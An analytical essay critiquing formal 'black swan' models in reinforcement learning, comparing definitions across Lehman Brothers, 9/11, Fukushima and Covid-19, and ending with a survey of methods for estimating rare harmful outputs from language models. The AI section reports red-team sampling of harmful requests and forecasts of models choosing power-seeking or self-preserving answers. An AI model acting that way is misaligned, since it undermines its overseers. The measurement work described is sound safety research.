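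The proof has a more serious problem. In the appendix, Lee and colleagues replace the true environment with a "safe perception", under which no event counts as an S-black swan. Such a perception can still be badly wrong, like that of the captain who knows the cost of a fire but gives it no weight. Choosing a perfectly accurate perception as the safe one would not solve the problem, because Assumption 1 requires the person to see every loss as no worse than it looks under the safe perception, and the definition of *u* makes small losses look worse than they are.

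The final step is also incomplete. They have to subtract an error due to probabilities from an error due to rewards, and they assert that the first is at most some fraction of the second. But they allow that fraction to equal 1, so the difference could be zero.

A simpler argument supports the main idea. Suppose a person perceives everything correctly except one event, with probability *p* and loss *L*, which they treat as impossible. They then underestimate the expected loss by *p* × *L*, and collecting more data through the same distorted perception doesn't reduce the error. The engine fire has a daily probability of 0.001 and a loss of 1,000, so the error is 1 a day.

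A person's errors can cancel out. A captain who ignores the fire but overestimates the cost of routine wear by 1 a day calculates the expected return from sailing uninsured correctly, but still wrongly refuses fire cover at 0.5 a day. If cover costs 2 a day, a captain who ignores only the fire gets the expected return wrong but is right to refuse. In their slides, Lee and colleagues present the theorem as a limit on how closely a person can approximate the best policy. But the theorem concerns only the value of a policy, and a person can make the wrong choice despite calculating that value correctly, or the right choice despite getting it wrong.

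The theorem also assumes that perception never changes. Over 10,000 days, a captain would have about ten engine fires and still give the next one no weight. This is plausible for the gambler, who never finds out that a ball was black, but much less so for the captain. The result is most relevant to errors that leave no trace in the record and to disasters that a person does not survive to learn from.

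Lee and colleagues argue that existing methods for making reinforcement learning safer do not solve the problem. They say that planning for the worst case makes a program too cautious, like someone who avoids all banks because any bank might fail, and that penalising variance does not help because rare events hardly affect it. The second point is wrong for very large losses, because variance depends on their squares. Ordinary damage contributes about 107 to the variance of the captain's daily reward in the open sea, and the fire would add about 1,000. Theorem 4 suggests a better objection, which is that if the fire has no weight in the perceived model, any worst case or variance calculated from that model will omit it.

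### How long until the event?

Theorem 5 is meant to give the number of steps *t* after which a person will have met an S-black swan with probability at least δ. The published condition is

*t* ≥ log(δ/*p*min) / log(1 − *p*max) + 1,

where *p*min and *p*max are limits on the chance of such an event at each step. The paper defines both by the same expression. In the slides, Lee and colleagues use ε_min for the first and ε for the second, so the paper probably contains a misprint.

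The formula is still wrong with the misprint corrected. If both limits are 0.001, it gives a minimum of about −6,200 days at sea for a 50 per cent chance of disaster and −6,800 for a 90 per cent chance. Any positive number of days satisfies a negative minimum, so the formula implies that a single day at sea brings a 90 per cent chance of disaster. The minimum also falls as the required probability rises, but it should rise.

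Two mistakes produce this result. Lee and colleagues use the probability that the first event happens at exactly step *t*, instead of at or before it. They then divide both sides of an inequality by a negative logarithm without reversing its direction.

The correct bound is elementary. If the event has probability *p* at each step, the chance of avoiding it for *t* steps is (1 − *p*)^*t*. For the chance of at least one event to reach δ,

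*t* ≥ log(1 − δ) / log(1 − *p*).

| Daily probability | Days for a 50% chance | Days for a 90% chance | Days for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 23,025 | 46,050 |

These waiting times are long enough if the probability is at least *p* every day, whatever happened on earlier days. The probability must also be calculated under the policy the person actually follows. Lee and colleagues use the best policy, but a captain who ignores a danger may run into it more often than one who sails sensibly.

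The theorem is meant to guide how often people should correct their perceptions, and the corrected formula can do that. A captain who faces a daily fire risk of 1 in 1,000 should review that risk at least every 51 days to keep the chance of a fire before the next review below 5 per cent. Someone else has to do the calculation, though, because the captain thinks the risk is zero.

### Do people give rare losses no weight?

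An S-black swan must get a weight of exactly zero. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve never gives zero weight to a possible loss, so no event could be an S-black swan for a captain with this curve. The curve also exaggerates small probabilities, turning the fire's probability of 0.001 into a weight of about 0.0084. A captain with this curve who put the cost of a fire at only 400 would still expect to lose about 3.4 a day, and would pay 0.5 for cover.

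Lee and colleagues present their curve as a summary of what prospect theory's researchers observed, but the curve conflicts with their own insurance example. They say most people would buy the insurance. Their curve gives a 1 per cent chance of a loss a weight below 1 per cent, and with the 1992 value function the person would refuse. Their appendix lists three cases of people misjudging rare events. Two of them, fear of plane crashes after news coverage and buying lottery tickets, involve exaggeration. Only the third, a worker in a dangerous job who has never seen an accident, matches their definition.

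There are two replies. First, people who learn about a risk from experience often choose as if rare losses mattered less than they should. But this is better evidence for low weights than for zero weights, and many people who act as if a loss were impossible never saw it in their sample. Second, the original 1979 version of prospect theory included an editing stage, in which people simplify a gamble before evaluating it and may discard extremely unlikely outcomes. Someone could therefore exaggerate a 1 per cent risk and ignore a one-in-a-million risk.

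The second reply fits an S-black swan better. On that reply, the curve is flat at zero, then jumps above the true probability, whereas Lee and colleagues require the weight of a loss to stay below its probability until the two meet. Their definition of an S-black swan needs only the flat part, so they could drop the rest of that requirement. They would then have to determine how small a probability must be before people discard it, which may vary with the person and the size of the loss.

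### Losses measured in dollars or thousands

The other condition is that a loss must look milder than it is. Under the 1992 value function, only losses above about 861 units do, so the same loss can meet the condition when measured in one unit and fail it in another.

Suppose a fire costs $50,000. Measured in dollars, it feels like a loss of about 30,700, so the owner seems to underestimate it. Measured in thousands of dollars, the loss is 50 and feels like about 70, so the owner seems to exaggerate it. Whether the fire is an S-black swan could therefore depend on the unit used to measure the loss.

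Tversky and Kahneman do not have this problem, because they use felt sizes only to compare options. Changing the unit multiplies all the felt sizes by the same factor, so it does not change any choice. The problem arises when Lee and colleagues subtract a felt size from a real loss, as if both were amounts of money.

They could avoid it by asking people what they think a loss would cost. A captain who expects a fire to cost $400 when it would cost $1,000 has underestimated it by $600, or 60,000 cents. The condition then makes sense in any unit, provided the margin *C* is converted too. But the condition would then rest on people's forecasts of losses, and the fitted curves of prospect theory would no longer be evidence for it.

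Those curves may not reflect misperception anyway. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) presents a model in which a decision-maker who makes no errors behaves much as prospect theory predicts when an irreversible catastrophe, such as bankruptcy, is possible. It can be correct to gamble near ruin and play safe at a comfortable distance from it. Suppose someone with $5 must pay a bill of $10 tonight or lose their boat. They should choose an even chance of winning or losing $5 over a sure gain of $3, because $8 will not cover the bill. With $12, the same person should take the sure gain, because losing $5 would leave them unable to pay.

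That model implies that researchers cannot infer from a person's choices alone that the person misjudges the size of a loss. The model is not meant to explain how people behave, and it leaves out probability weighting, so it is not evidence about whether people ignore rare events.

### The robustness gap

The main extension of this work is by two of the same researchers. Jin and Lee shift attention from the value of a single policy to the cost of choosing the wrong one. They define the *robustness gap* as

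Δ = *V*(π*) − *V*(π†),

where *V* is the expected return in the true environment, π* is the best policy there, and π† is the policy that looks best in the perceived model. In the two-day boat example, the best policy costs 5 and the chosen one costs 10, so the gap is 5.

Jin and Lee say that a black swan event occurs when this gap is large. By this definition, a black swan event is a feature of a plan and can exist even if nothing dramatic ever happens. A captain who wrongly believes the open sea is dangerous and stays in the bay gives up about 30 in expected return (60 instead of 90), and this loss counts towards the gap even though no boat is harmed. A captain who correctly refuses overpriced insurance and then has a fire suffers a disaster, but there is no gap.

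In a footnote, they describe black swans more broadly, as catastrophes outside the current model that get "near-zero probability or insufficient negative cost". Lee and colleagues required both errors, but the "or" means that either is enough, so the footnote also covers the captain who knew the cost of a fire but ignored its probability.

Their lower bound on the gap depends on three conditions:

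1. The person values the best policy almost correctly, with an error of at most ε*.
2. The person misjudges the value of the chosen policy by at least *c*.
3. In the perceived model, the chosen policy looks better than the best one by at most δ.

The gap is then at least *c* − δ − ε*. In the boat example, the captain values protection correctly, so ε* is 0. Going without protection appears to cost nothing but really costs 10, so *c* is 10. It also looks better than protection by 5, so δ is 5. The bound is 10 − 5 − 0 = 5, which equals the true gap.

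This result is correct, and unlike Theorem 4 it concerns the quality of decisions. It follows from basic arithmetic once the conditions hold, so the hard question is how often they hold. The second condition matters most because it assumes that the person has badly misjudged the policy they chose.

### Does the mathematics make black swans inevitable?

Jin and Lee argue that large gaps are inevitable in sufficiently complex AI systems. They begin by adapting the first three theorems and repeat the claim that no gap can arise with only two states. Lee and colleagues' paper appeared at ICLR 2025 and Jin and Lee's at ICML 2025, both major machine-learning conferences, and neither conference version corrects the error. The boat example also refutes the claim as Jin and Lee repeat it. Multiplying all the costs in that example by 1,000 would raise the gap from 5 to 5,000.

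Theorem 3 also changes. In the original, a given distortion leads to the wrong policy in *some* environment. In the new version, *any* environment with at least three states and two steps has some distortion that makes the chosen policy catastrophically bad. This claim is false if every action has the same consequences, because all policies are then equally good.

Even where the new version holds, it proves only that someone *could* misperceive the environment in a disastrous way, not that anyone will. Jin and Lee nevertheless use it to justify their second condition and conclude that black swans are inevitable in any environment rich enough to contain rare, severe outcomes. In support, they also cite a simplified form of Theorem 4's bound, which omits the subtracted term that can make the bound negative.

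Jin and Lee also infer a permanent gap between perceived and actual risk from disagreement among AI researchers. Some believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and others consider the danger negligible, so at least one group must be wrong. But if two captains disagree about the risk of fire, the one in charge may be right. Even a captain who is wrong may choose correctly if insurance is cheap enough to be worth buying on either estimate. New evidence can also end a disagreement.

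The corrected version of Theorem 5 better supports the word "inevitable". If an ignored event keeps a fixed chance of happening, and people keep exposing themselves to it without changing their minds, the probability that it has happened approaches 1 over time. But this can take very long. An event with a one-in-a-million chance each day takes about 1,900 years to reach an even chance of having happened. People can also change their minds, and Jin and Lee themselves recommend that they relearn the distorted probabilities and rewards to shrink the gap.

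Jin and Lee's best evidence that surprises will continue is historical. Researchers discovered that tiny changes to an input could fool a neural network, then that these attacks also worked on physical objects, and then that an attacker could plant a hidden weakness during training. They say the field considered each kind of attack unlikely or impractical until somebody demonstrated it. This record is a good reason to expect more such surprises, but it cannot show how many there will be or how much harm they will do.

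## Four disasters classified under each definition

Writers who disagree about what a black swan is tend to illustrate their definitions with the same few disasters, including the collapse of Lehman Brothers, the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Covid-19. A case can refute a factual claim attached to a definition, but not the definition itself, which is a choice about how to use a word. Lee and colleagues make such a factual claim about Lehman Brothers.

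### Lehman Brothers, 2008

Lee and colleagues' opening example is the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers on the weekend of 14 September 2008. They write that the bank went bankrupt within 72 hours "without any precursor", and that only investors' perception of it changed in that time. As evidence, they say that a US government figure for the bank's capacity to absorb losses stayed at 11.7 per cent throughout. On their account, investors had been acting rationally on a false belief and then discovered their mistake.

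This is only partly right. Gennaioli and Shleifer, in *How Our Beliefs Led to the Great Recession*, an excerpt from their book on the crisis, agree that no major economic news came out that weekend. But they report that Lehman had been in trouble for months and that people expected somebody to buy it. American banks had been making large losses as the mortgage market deteriorated, so there were many precursors.

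A change in perceptions alone would still have changed the environment, because in a bank run other people's beliefs are part of each investor's environment. Suppose a bank owes 100 investors $1 million each. Its assets will bring in $105 million if it holds them for a year, but only $80 million if it has to sell them today. An investor who expects the others to stay can safely stay too and be repaid in full. One who expects them to leave should hurry, because the bank can pay only the first 80 and those who stay will get nothing. The bank's assets are the same in both cases.

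For a single investor, then, the payoffs changed during those 72 hours. A modeller can treat the environment as stationary by including everyone's beliefs in its state, but in that case the state changed, and the investors who fled may have perceived the new state correctly. The 11.7 per cent figure does not show otherwise, because a bank that can absorb its losses may still run out of cash if all its lenders want their money back at once.

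Lee and colleagues' argument would be better if it placed the misperception earlier, in the years when investors thought too little about such a crisis.

### A model of neglected risks

In *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2012) model that idea. An asset can end up in one of three states: growth, a downturn or a recession. Investors and banks think only about the two most likely states. Investors want completely safe securities, so they judge a security by the worst outcome they consider.

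Suppose the asset pays 120 in growth (an 89 per cent chance), 80 in a downturn (6 per cent) and 50 in a recession (5 per cent). Banks sell claims on it that promise a fixed payment. Anyone who remembered the recession would promise no more than 50 in total. Because everyone has forgotten it, the banks promise 80, and they and their buyers believe the claims are perfectly safe.

Mildly bad news then raises the chance of a recession from 5 to 6.4 per cent and that of a downturn only from 6 to 6.1 per cent. The recession is now the second most likely state, so investors start to consider it and stop considering the downturn. They realise that the claims might pay only 50 of the promised 80, value them at 62.5 per cent of a truly safe bond, and try to sell. The banks still expect to pay, on average, about 97 per cent of what they promised. They would buy the claims back for more than investors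 think they are worth, but they may not have the cash. If they don't, the price collapses, even though nobody in the model has borrowed money.

The model supports Lee and colleagues in one respect. The recession was possible from the beginning, people gave it no weight, and the news gave them information about the world but did not change how it worked. But the neglect also created part of the loss, as it did with AIG's sales of mortgage protection. If everyone had taken the possibility of a recession into account, the banks would have promised 50, and there would have been no unsafe claims to sell off.

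A model can show that neglect is enough to cause a panic, but we need evidence of what people believed at the time to tell whether it caused this one. Gennaioli and Shleifer quote Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, who felt in May 2008 that the worst was probably over, and Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, who said in June that the danger of a substantial downturn seemed to have faded. In early August, the Federal Reserve and professional forecasters still predicted growth. Some of this evidence may overstate how confident people were, because officials have reasons to sound calm in public and banks have reasons to send clients reassuring forecasts.

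Gennaioli and colleagues accept that investors knew house prices could fall and borrowers could default. Investors were surprised by how fast prices fell and how badly this hurt securities with the top credit rating. *Neglected Risks*, a shorter paper by Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015), cites research which found that investors had not contemplated a fall as large as the one that happened. In Aven's terms, a fall in house prices was an expected hazard, and the size of this one was at most a dismissed event.

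The 2015 paper also offers an explanation for why investors did not panic when another investment bank, Bear Stearns, collapsed, but did after Lehman. In its model, investors exaggerate the probability of whichever outcome the latest news has made relatively more likely. After a boom they ignore scattered bad news until enough accumulates, and then they overreact. However, the formula requires little bad news to trigger that overreaction. In the most extreme version of the model, investors switch from complete confidence to complete pessimism as soon as the ratio of bad news to good exceeds the odds of a loss that a rational person would have given at the height of the boom. If those odds were 6 to 94, seven pieces of bad news for every 94 good ones would be enough. The news of 2007 and early 2008 was surely worse than that, so the model predicts a panic well before September.

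According to a review published by the Cato Institute, Gennaioli and Shleifer's book tries to explain this same lull, and it is too early to tell whether their approach will fulfill its promise.

Taleb denies that the 2008 financial crisis was a Black Swan. Mueller and Stewart (2016), in *The curse of the Black Swan*, quote him comparing it to the crash of a plane flown by an incompetent pilot, which is almost certain to happen eventually. They find this puzzling because, as Taleb repeatedly points out, the timing and extent of the crisis astonished people. Barth and Schreft count the crisis as a Black Swan. They argue that, although there had been severe crises before, this one permanently changed how people understood the links between financial firms.

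### The attacks of 11 September 2001

The people who planned the attacks knew what was coming. After the Eiffel Tower plot of 1994, some officials and writers knew that such an attack was possible, and Mueller and Stewart report that people had discussed the idea for years. Most of the victims presumably had no reason to think about it.

Definitions that depend on an individual classify the September 11 attacks differently from those that depend on a community. For Taleb, the attacks were a black swan to the victims but not to the planners, and there is no further fact about whether they were one. Barth and Schreft call them a black swan without qualification because they transformed the common view of terrorism on American soil, and say this holds even though the attacks fulfilled the planners' vision. Haugen and Vinnem's definition excludes the attacks because of the earlier plot.

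Under Aven's scheme, the attack's classification depends on what an organisation knew and how likely it thought the event was. For an agency that had heard of the 1994 plot but thought a repeat too unlikely to plan for, the attack was a known event it had dismissed. For an airline that had never heard of the plot, the attack was an unknown known.

The attacks fit Lee and colleagues' definition badly. Attackers, unlike storms, look for weaknesses that their victims have overlooked. Correcting the victims' perception would therefore have changed the environment, as Taleb's point about locked cockpit doors implies.

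### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami over the defences of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and reactors melted down. Tsunamis were a known danger in Japan, where people have built defences against them for centuries. PMI's *Assessing risk*, a project-management paper, reports that planners thought a wave that size too improbable to prepare for. That makes the disaster a dismissed event in Aven's classification.

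We can roughly estimate the risk from the waves of 869 and 1611, which Paté-Cornell says the designers ignored. The record contains two such waves in the 1,100 years between 869 and about 1970, when the plant was nearing completion. If the risk is constant, a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 7 per cent chance of being hit by one. The estimate falls to about 4 per cent if we leave out the wave of 869 because the record starts with it. Both figures are far too high to ignore at a nuclear plant, although two events are very little data and old chronicles are a poor guide to wave height.

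Of the four disasters, Fukushima comes closest to an S-black swan. The geology that produces tsunamis hardly changes over a thousand years, so the surprise did not come from a change in the world. The planners also seem to have given a real danger no weight in their decisions. But Lee and colleagues' definition also requires that the planners underestimated the harm. Barth and Schreft say that people understood that a meltdown was possible and what it would do, and that the consequences were broadly as expected. If the planners knew how bad a meltdown would be and misjudged only its likelihood, the accident does not meet the definition.

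Barth and Schreft classify Fukushima as a white swan, which implies that it was well understood. Experts understood meltdowns, but the plant's planners had misjudged the likelihood of the tsunami that caused this one. The label therefore fits the nuclear industry's knowledge of accidents better than the planners' estimate of the tsunami risk.

### Covid-19

Experts had warned of a global pandemic for many years before 2020. The virus that caused Covid-19 was new, but a related coronavirus had caused the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which infected about 8,000 people and killed fewer than 800. Health officials stopped SARS by strictly isolating people with symptoms.

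According to Barth and Schreft, two things had changed by 2020. People with SARS were most infectious in their second week of illness, while people with Covid-19 were most infectious before symptoms appeared or soon after. The world was also more connected, with international tourist arrivals rising from 698 million in 2002 to almost 1,465 million in 2019. Isolating the sick could no longer contain the outbreak, and within a year the virus had killed more than 2 million people. An official who relied on the experience of SARS was therefore using evidence from different conditions, as the changing-world view would predict.

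Taleb calls the pandemic a white swan. The economist Kay (2020), in *Coronavirus*, says it was neither a black swan nor a low-probability event. Barth and Schreft call it a black swan because it changed people's understanding of how fast a disease could spread and how heavily supply chains depended on one another. They concede that there had been pandemics before and that experts had predicted another, so it can qualify only under the part of their definition that includes badly misunderstood events.

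Whether Covid-19 counts as a black swan also depends on how narrowly one describes the event, as with Vermeulen's distinction between the outbreak and its consequences. In 2019 it was safe to predict another pandemic, but not that a virus would close most of the world's schools the next spring. Hardly anyone could call Covid-19 a black swan on the broadest description, but even Haugen and Vinnem could on the narrowest, since a new type of virus counts as an unknown unknown.

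### Does the diagnostic tool measure surprise?

Barth and Schreft's diagnostic checklist covers reactions to an event. Under each of its five headings, it describes what to expect for every colour of swan and for ducks.

| | Black swan | White swan | Duck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official intervention | Large-scale | Minimal | None |
| News coverage | Almost constant for an extended period | Brief, perhaps the biggest story of the month | About a week |
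| Coordination between jurisdictions | Major new agreements and bodies | Limited adjustments | None |
| Changes by private firms | Whole industries reorganise | Updated practices | Business as usual |
| Legislation | New and far-reaching | Interest, but no new laws | Little or no interest |

Grey swans fall between black and white swans. No single heading determines the classification, and Barth and Schreft want users to compare the descriptions with one another, not with a fixed numerical standard.

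Reactions can be evidence of surprise, because a government with a tested plan can follow it, while one taken by surprise has to improvise and then write new laws. After the 2008 crisis, Congress overhauled financial regulation and governments created the international Financial Stability Board. But great damage can prompt the same reactions without any surprise.

Barth and Schreft's examples suggest that they often choose a swan's colour by the amount of damage. In 1993, terrorists exploded a van in the garage of the World Trade Center, hoping to topple one tower onto the other. They killed six people. Barth and Schreft call this a grey swan because the harm was limited, and they attribute the tower's failure to fall to the position of the van and the construction of the building. If the van had been parked somewhere else, the same attack might have been a black swan, even though people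 would have known just as much about it beforehand. They also classify SARS as a grey swan because of its small scale. But their scheme uses harm to separate swans from ducks, not to set the colour, so both events should have been classified as ducks.

They classify the 1986 Chernobyl accident as grey because people learned relatively little from it, although they say the international response and news coverage would have qualified it as black. How much people learned is a better test than anything in the tool. A historian can find out how surprised a community was by comparing its models, plans and textbooks from before and after the event to see how much it had to rewrite.

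### When the reaction is the impact

Mueller and Stewart argue that most of an unexpected event's impact comes from how people react to it. They mainly compare the attacks of 2001 with the 1985 bombing of an Air India airliner, which killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadians. Relative to population, Canada lost about as many people as the United States did in 2001. Canada tightened airport security and opened a police investigation, and the long-term consequences were small. After the 2001 attacks, the United States invaded Afghanistan and later Iraq.

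They make a similar comparison between the tsunami and the nuclear accident in Japan. The tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people without provoking an extreme reaction, while the nuclear accident provoked one even though it appeared to have killed nobody when they wrote. They think the accident may become a black swan and the tsunami may not. This conflicts with Barth and Schreft's classification of Fukushima as a white swan, since their tool associates white swans with minimal intervention and brief news coverage.

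If Mueller and Stewart are right, the diagnostic tool is also circular. A strong reaction adds to an event's impact, which helps the event qualify as a swan, and the same reaction then counts as evidence that the swan was black.

Their argument has limits. In absolute numbers, the 2001 attacks killed about nine times as many people as the Air India bombing, and a government may reasonably respond to an attacker's capabilities as well as to its own proportional losses. Reaction also can't explain most of the harm from Covid-19, because the virus itself killed millions. Lockdowns added economic damage but prevented some infections, so the total harm might have been greater without any reaction. The argument works best for terrorism, where the direct damage is usually small compared with the damage a state can do in response.

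Mueller and Stewart also dispute Taleb's larger claim that black swans explain almost everything important. They point out that life expectancy was around 35 years everywhere until well into the nineteenth century and has since more than doubled in most places, mainly through gradual improvement. Even penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered by chance in 1928, did not become a usable medicine until more than a decade later, when Howard Florey and others worked out how to mass-produce it. Taleb can reply that the chance discovery had to come first. Settling the dispute would require a way to divide credit between a discovery and its development, which neither side offers.

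### The classifications side by side

Some verdicts in the table come from the people who proposed the definitions, and others come from applying those definitions to the disasters. Taleb's verdicts are his own except the one on Fukushima, and Barth and Schreft's are all their own. Lee and colleagues discuss Lehman Brothers as evidence for their hypothesis but do not test any of the four disasters against their formal conditions.

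| Definition | Lehman Brothers and the 2008 crisis | 11 September 2001 | Fukushima | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taleb | Not black | Black for the victims, not for the planners | Black for people who trusted the plant's defences | White |
| Aven | Dismissed event | Dismissed event or unknown known, depending on the organisation | Dismissed event | Unknown unknown as a new virus, dismissed event as a pandemic |
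| Haugen and Vinnem | Not black | Not black | Not black | Black only if the event is the new virus |
| Barth and Schreft | Black | Black | White | Black |
| Lee and colleagues | Doubtful, because beliefs changed the payoffs | Poor fit, because attackers exploit what victims overlook | Closest fit, if planners also underestimated the harm | Possible only if planners gave a pandemic no weight |

No two rows agree on all four cases. Most of the disagreements come from the choice of observer and from how narrowly each author describes the event, so they remain even when everyone accepts the same facts. The entries for Lee and colleagues depend instead on what people believed, which nobody has fully established.

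### Hindsight and selection

Hindsight affects accident reports just as it affects lists of the warnings before the 2001 attacks. The PMI paper concludes that "in hindsight" planners should have recognised the risk at Fukushima. This judges the planners using information they did not have.

Gennaioli and Shleifer describe a 2017 survey in which leading economists rated twelve possible causes of the financial crisis. Underestimation of risk came second, just behind flawed regulation and supervision. They acknowledge that the economists had hindsight. The forecasts from August 2008 are stronger evidence because the forecasters made them before they knew the outcome. An accident investigator could similarly give the original documents to engineers who do not know what happened and ask which risks they would act on.

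A second problem is that all four events became famous because they were disastrous, so they cannot show how often a misjudged risk leads to disaster. To find out, a researcher would also need to study banks that made the same assumptions and survived, and coastal power stations with equally weak defences that no large wave has reached. Mueller and Stewart accuse Taleb of this kind of selection, because he calls an event a Black Swan only if its impact was extreme. They suggest starting from events that were surprising and gripped the public, then checking which had lasting effects. This is a better design, although they chose their examples by hand rather than sampling from a complete list.

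People also forget warnings about disasters that never came. In the months after September 2001, American intelligence agencies were almost unanimous that a second, worse wave of attacks was imminent, but it did not happen. In 2009, health authorities launched a major response to a new strain of H1N1 flu, which killed about as many people as an ordinary flu season. If either warning had proved correct, accounts of the disaster would now mention it.

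Suppose a certain kind of disaster strikes in one year out of 100. Serious warnings come before 90 per cent of the disasters, but they also appear in 10 per cent of the years without one. An investigator who studies only disasters will find an ignored warning nine times out of ten and may conclude that officials were negligent. An official who receives such a warning, however, faces only about a 1 in 12 chance of disaster. Acting may still be right if a precaution that would prevent the disaster costs less than a twelfth of the damage. To judge whether the official was negligent, the investigator needs to know that cost and how many similar warnings had not been followed by a disaster.

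## Rare failures measured in AI systems

AI developers can give the same model the same request many times to see how often it fails, whereas nobody can rerun 2008 to see how often the same conditions would have brought down a bank. The model does not change between updates. If the mix of requests also stays the same, the environment is stationary, and any failure that surprises the developer was possible from the start.

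Most of the evidence concerns *language models*, programs that write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing each token partly at random.

### What a clean test rules out

If a developer tries 10,000 requests and sees no dangerous answers, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000, because at that rate a test of this size would produce no failures only about 5 per cent of the time. If users then send a billion similar requests, they could receive anywhere from zero to about 300,000 dangerous answers. To lower that upper limit to one, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

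A failure that happens once in a million requests has a 99 per cent chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests, yet it would happen about 1,000 times in a billion requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of requests a day. Even at a million requests a day, such a failure would happen at least once on about 63 per cent of days.

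### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Some failures are common enough to appear within a few tries. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

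A fall of this kind does not necessarily reveal a new weakness. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 88.5 per cent of the time and sixteen in a row right 61 per cent of the time. The lower figures matter to anyone who wants to automate a task with many steps.

These rates overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues started each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. Of the wrong answers, 73 per cent involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. A developer can find failures this frequent by running each test several times.

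### Thousands of answers to one request

Angell and colleagues looked for much rarer failures. They gave 313 harmful requests from a standard safety test to five small models trained to refuse such requests. They first collected one answer per request, generated by taking the most likely token at each step. They then collected 10,000 randomly varied answers to each request, and another language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

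| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Occasional mistakes by the judge could explain part of this increase. If it wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests would have at least one answer flagged as harmful even if the model never gave a harmful one. But the judge flagged nothing for 82 per cent of the requests to Olmo-3-7B. Unless false alarms were much more common with the other models, they cannot explain most of the 74 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

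Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They altered a copy of each model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which made harmful answers more common. They then sampled answers from the altered copy and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered copy.

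Suppose a harmful answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance under the original model and a 1 in 10 chance under the altered copy. A sample of 500 answers from the original will probably contain no harmful ones. A sample of 500 from the copy will contain about 50, each with a weight of 1/1,000. Their total weight is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate, 1 in 10,000.

In the experiments, this method matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's internal parameters, and its accuracy depends on the judge. Angell and colleagues tested it on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering, so its performance on AI agents that carry out long tasks is unknown. Its smallest estimates are hard to check, because 10,000 samples reveal little about a probability of one in a billion.

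### Extrapolating from the worst test results

Developers also want to know about requests they have not tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, starts from each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that sending it once produces the unwanted behaviour. Most requests have a tiny probability, and much of the danger comes from the few with the highest.

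Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large *n*,

−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*),

and they estimate *c* and *k* from the ten most dangerous requests in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory.

Suppose one test request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. Testing ten times as many requests cuts the number of zeros in the odds by a third, from six to four. If the pattern continues, the worst request in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60, and the worst in a million about 1 in 15. A developer could therefore foresee a serious problem without having seen any harmful answers.

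To test the method, Jones and colleagues used a model to write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all asking for instructions on making it. They sent these requests to versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. From 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For most of these forecasts, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated without generating answers.

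The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were typically wrong by a factor of more than 3,000. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test results instead of only the most extreme ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

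The method also worked in a more realistic test, in which Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75 per cent of cases. In another test, they varied the standing instructions that tell a model its job, and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, or 14 on the questions where no test instruction had yet made the bad answer the more likely one.

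These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion user requests is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but a small error in the slope matters more the further one extrapolates, as Taleb found with tail exponents. In the example above, if each tenfold increase had cut the number of zeros by a fifth instead of a third, the forecast for a million requests would be about 1 in 110 instead of 1 in 15.

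Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with 7,725 reworded requests. They used 30 per cent of the requests to predict the worst risk among the rest, and the prediction was accurate. However, they split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same request appeared in both groups. Forecasting the risk from entirely new requests would be harder.

### Estimating what sampling never finds

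The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, studies failures so rare that the available tests will probably never produce one. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) call the problem of estimating the probability of such failures *low-probability estimation*. Their harmless stand-in for a catastrophe was a model ranking one particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely next token.

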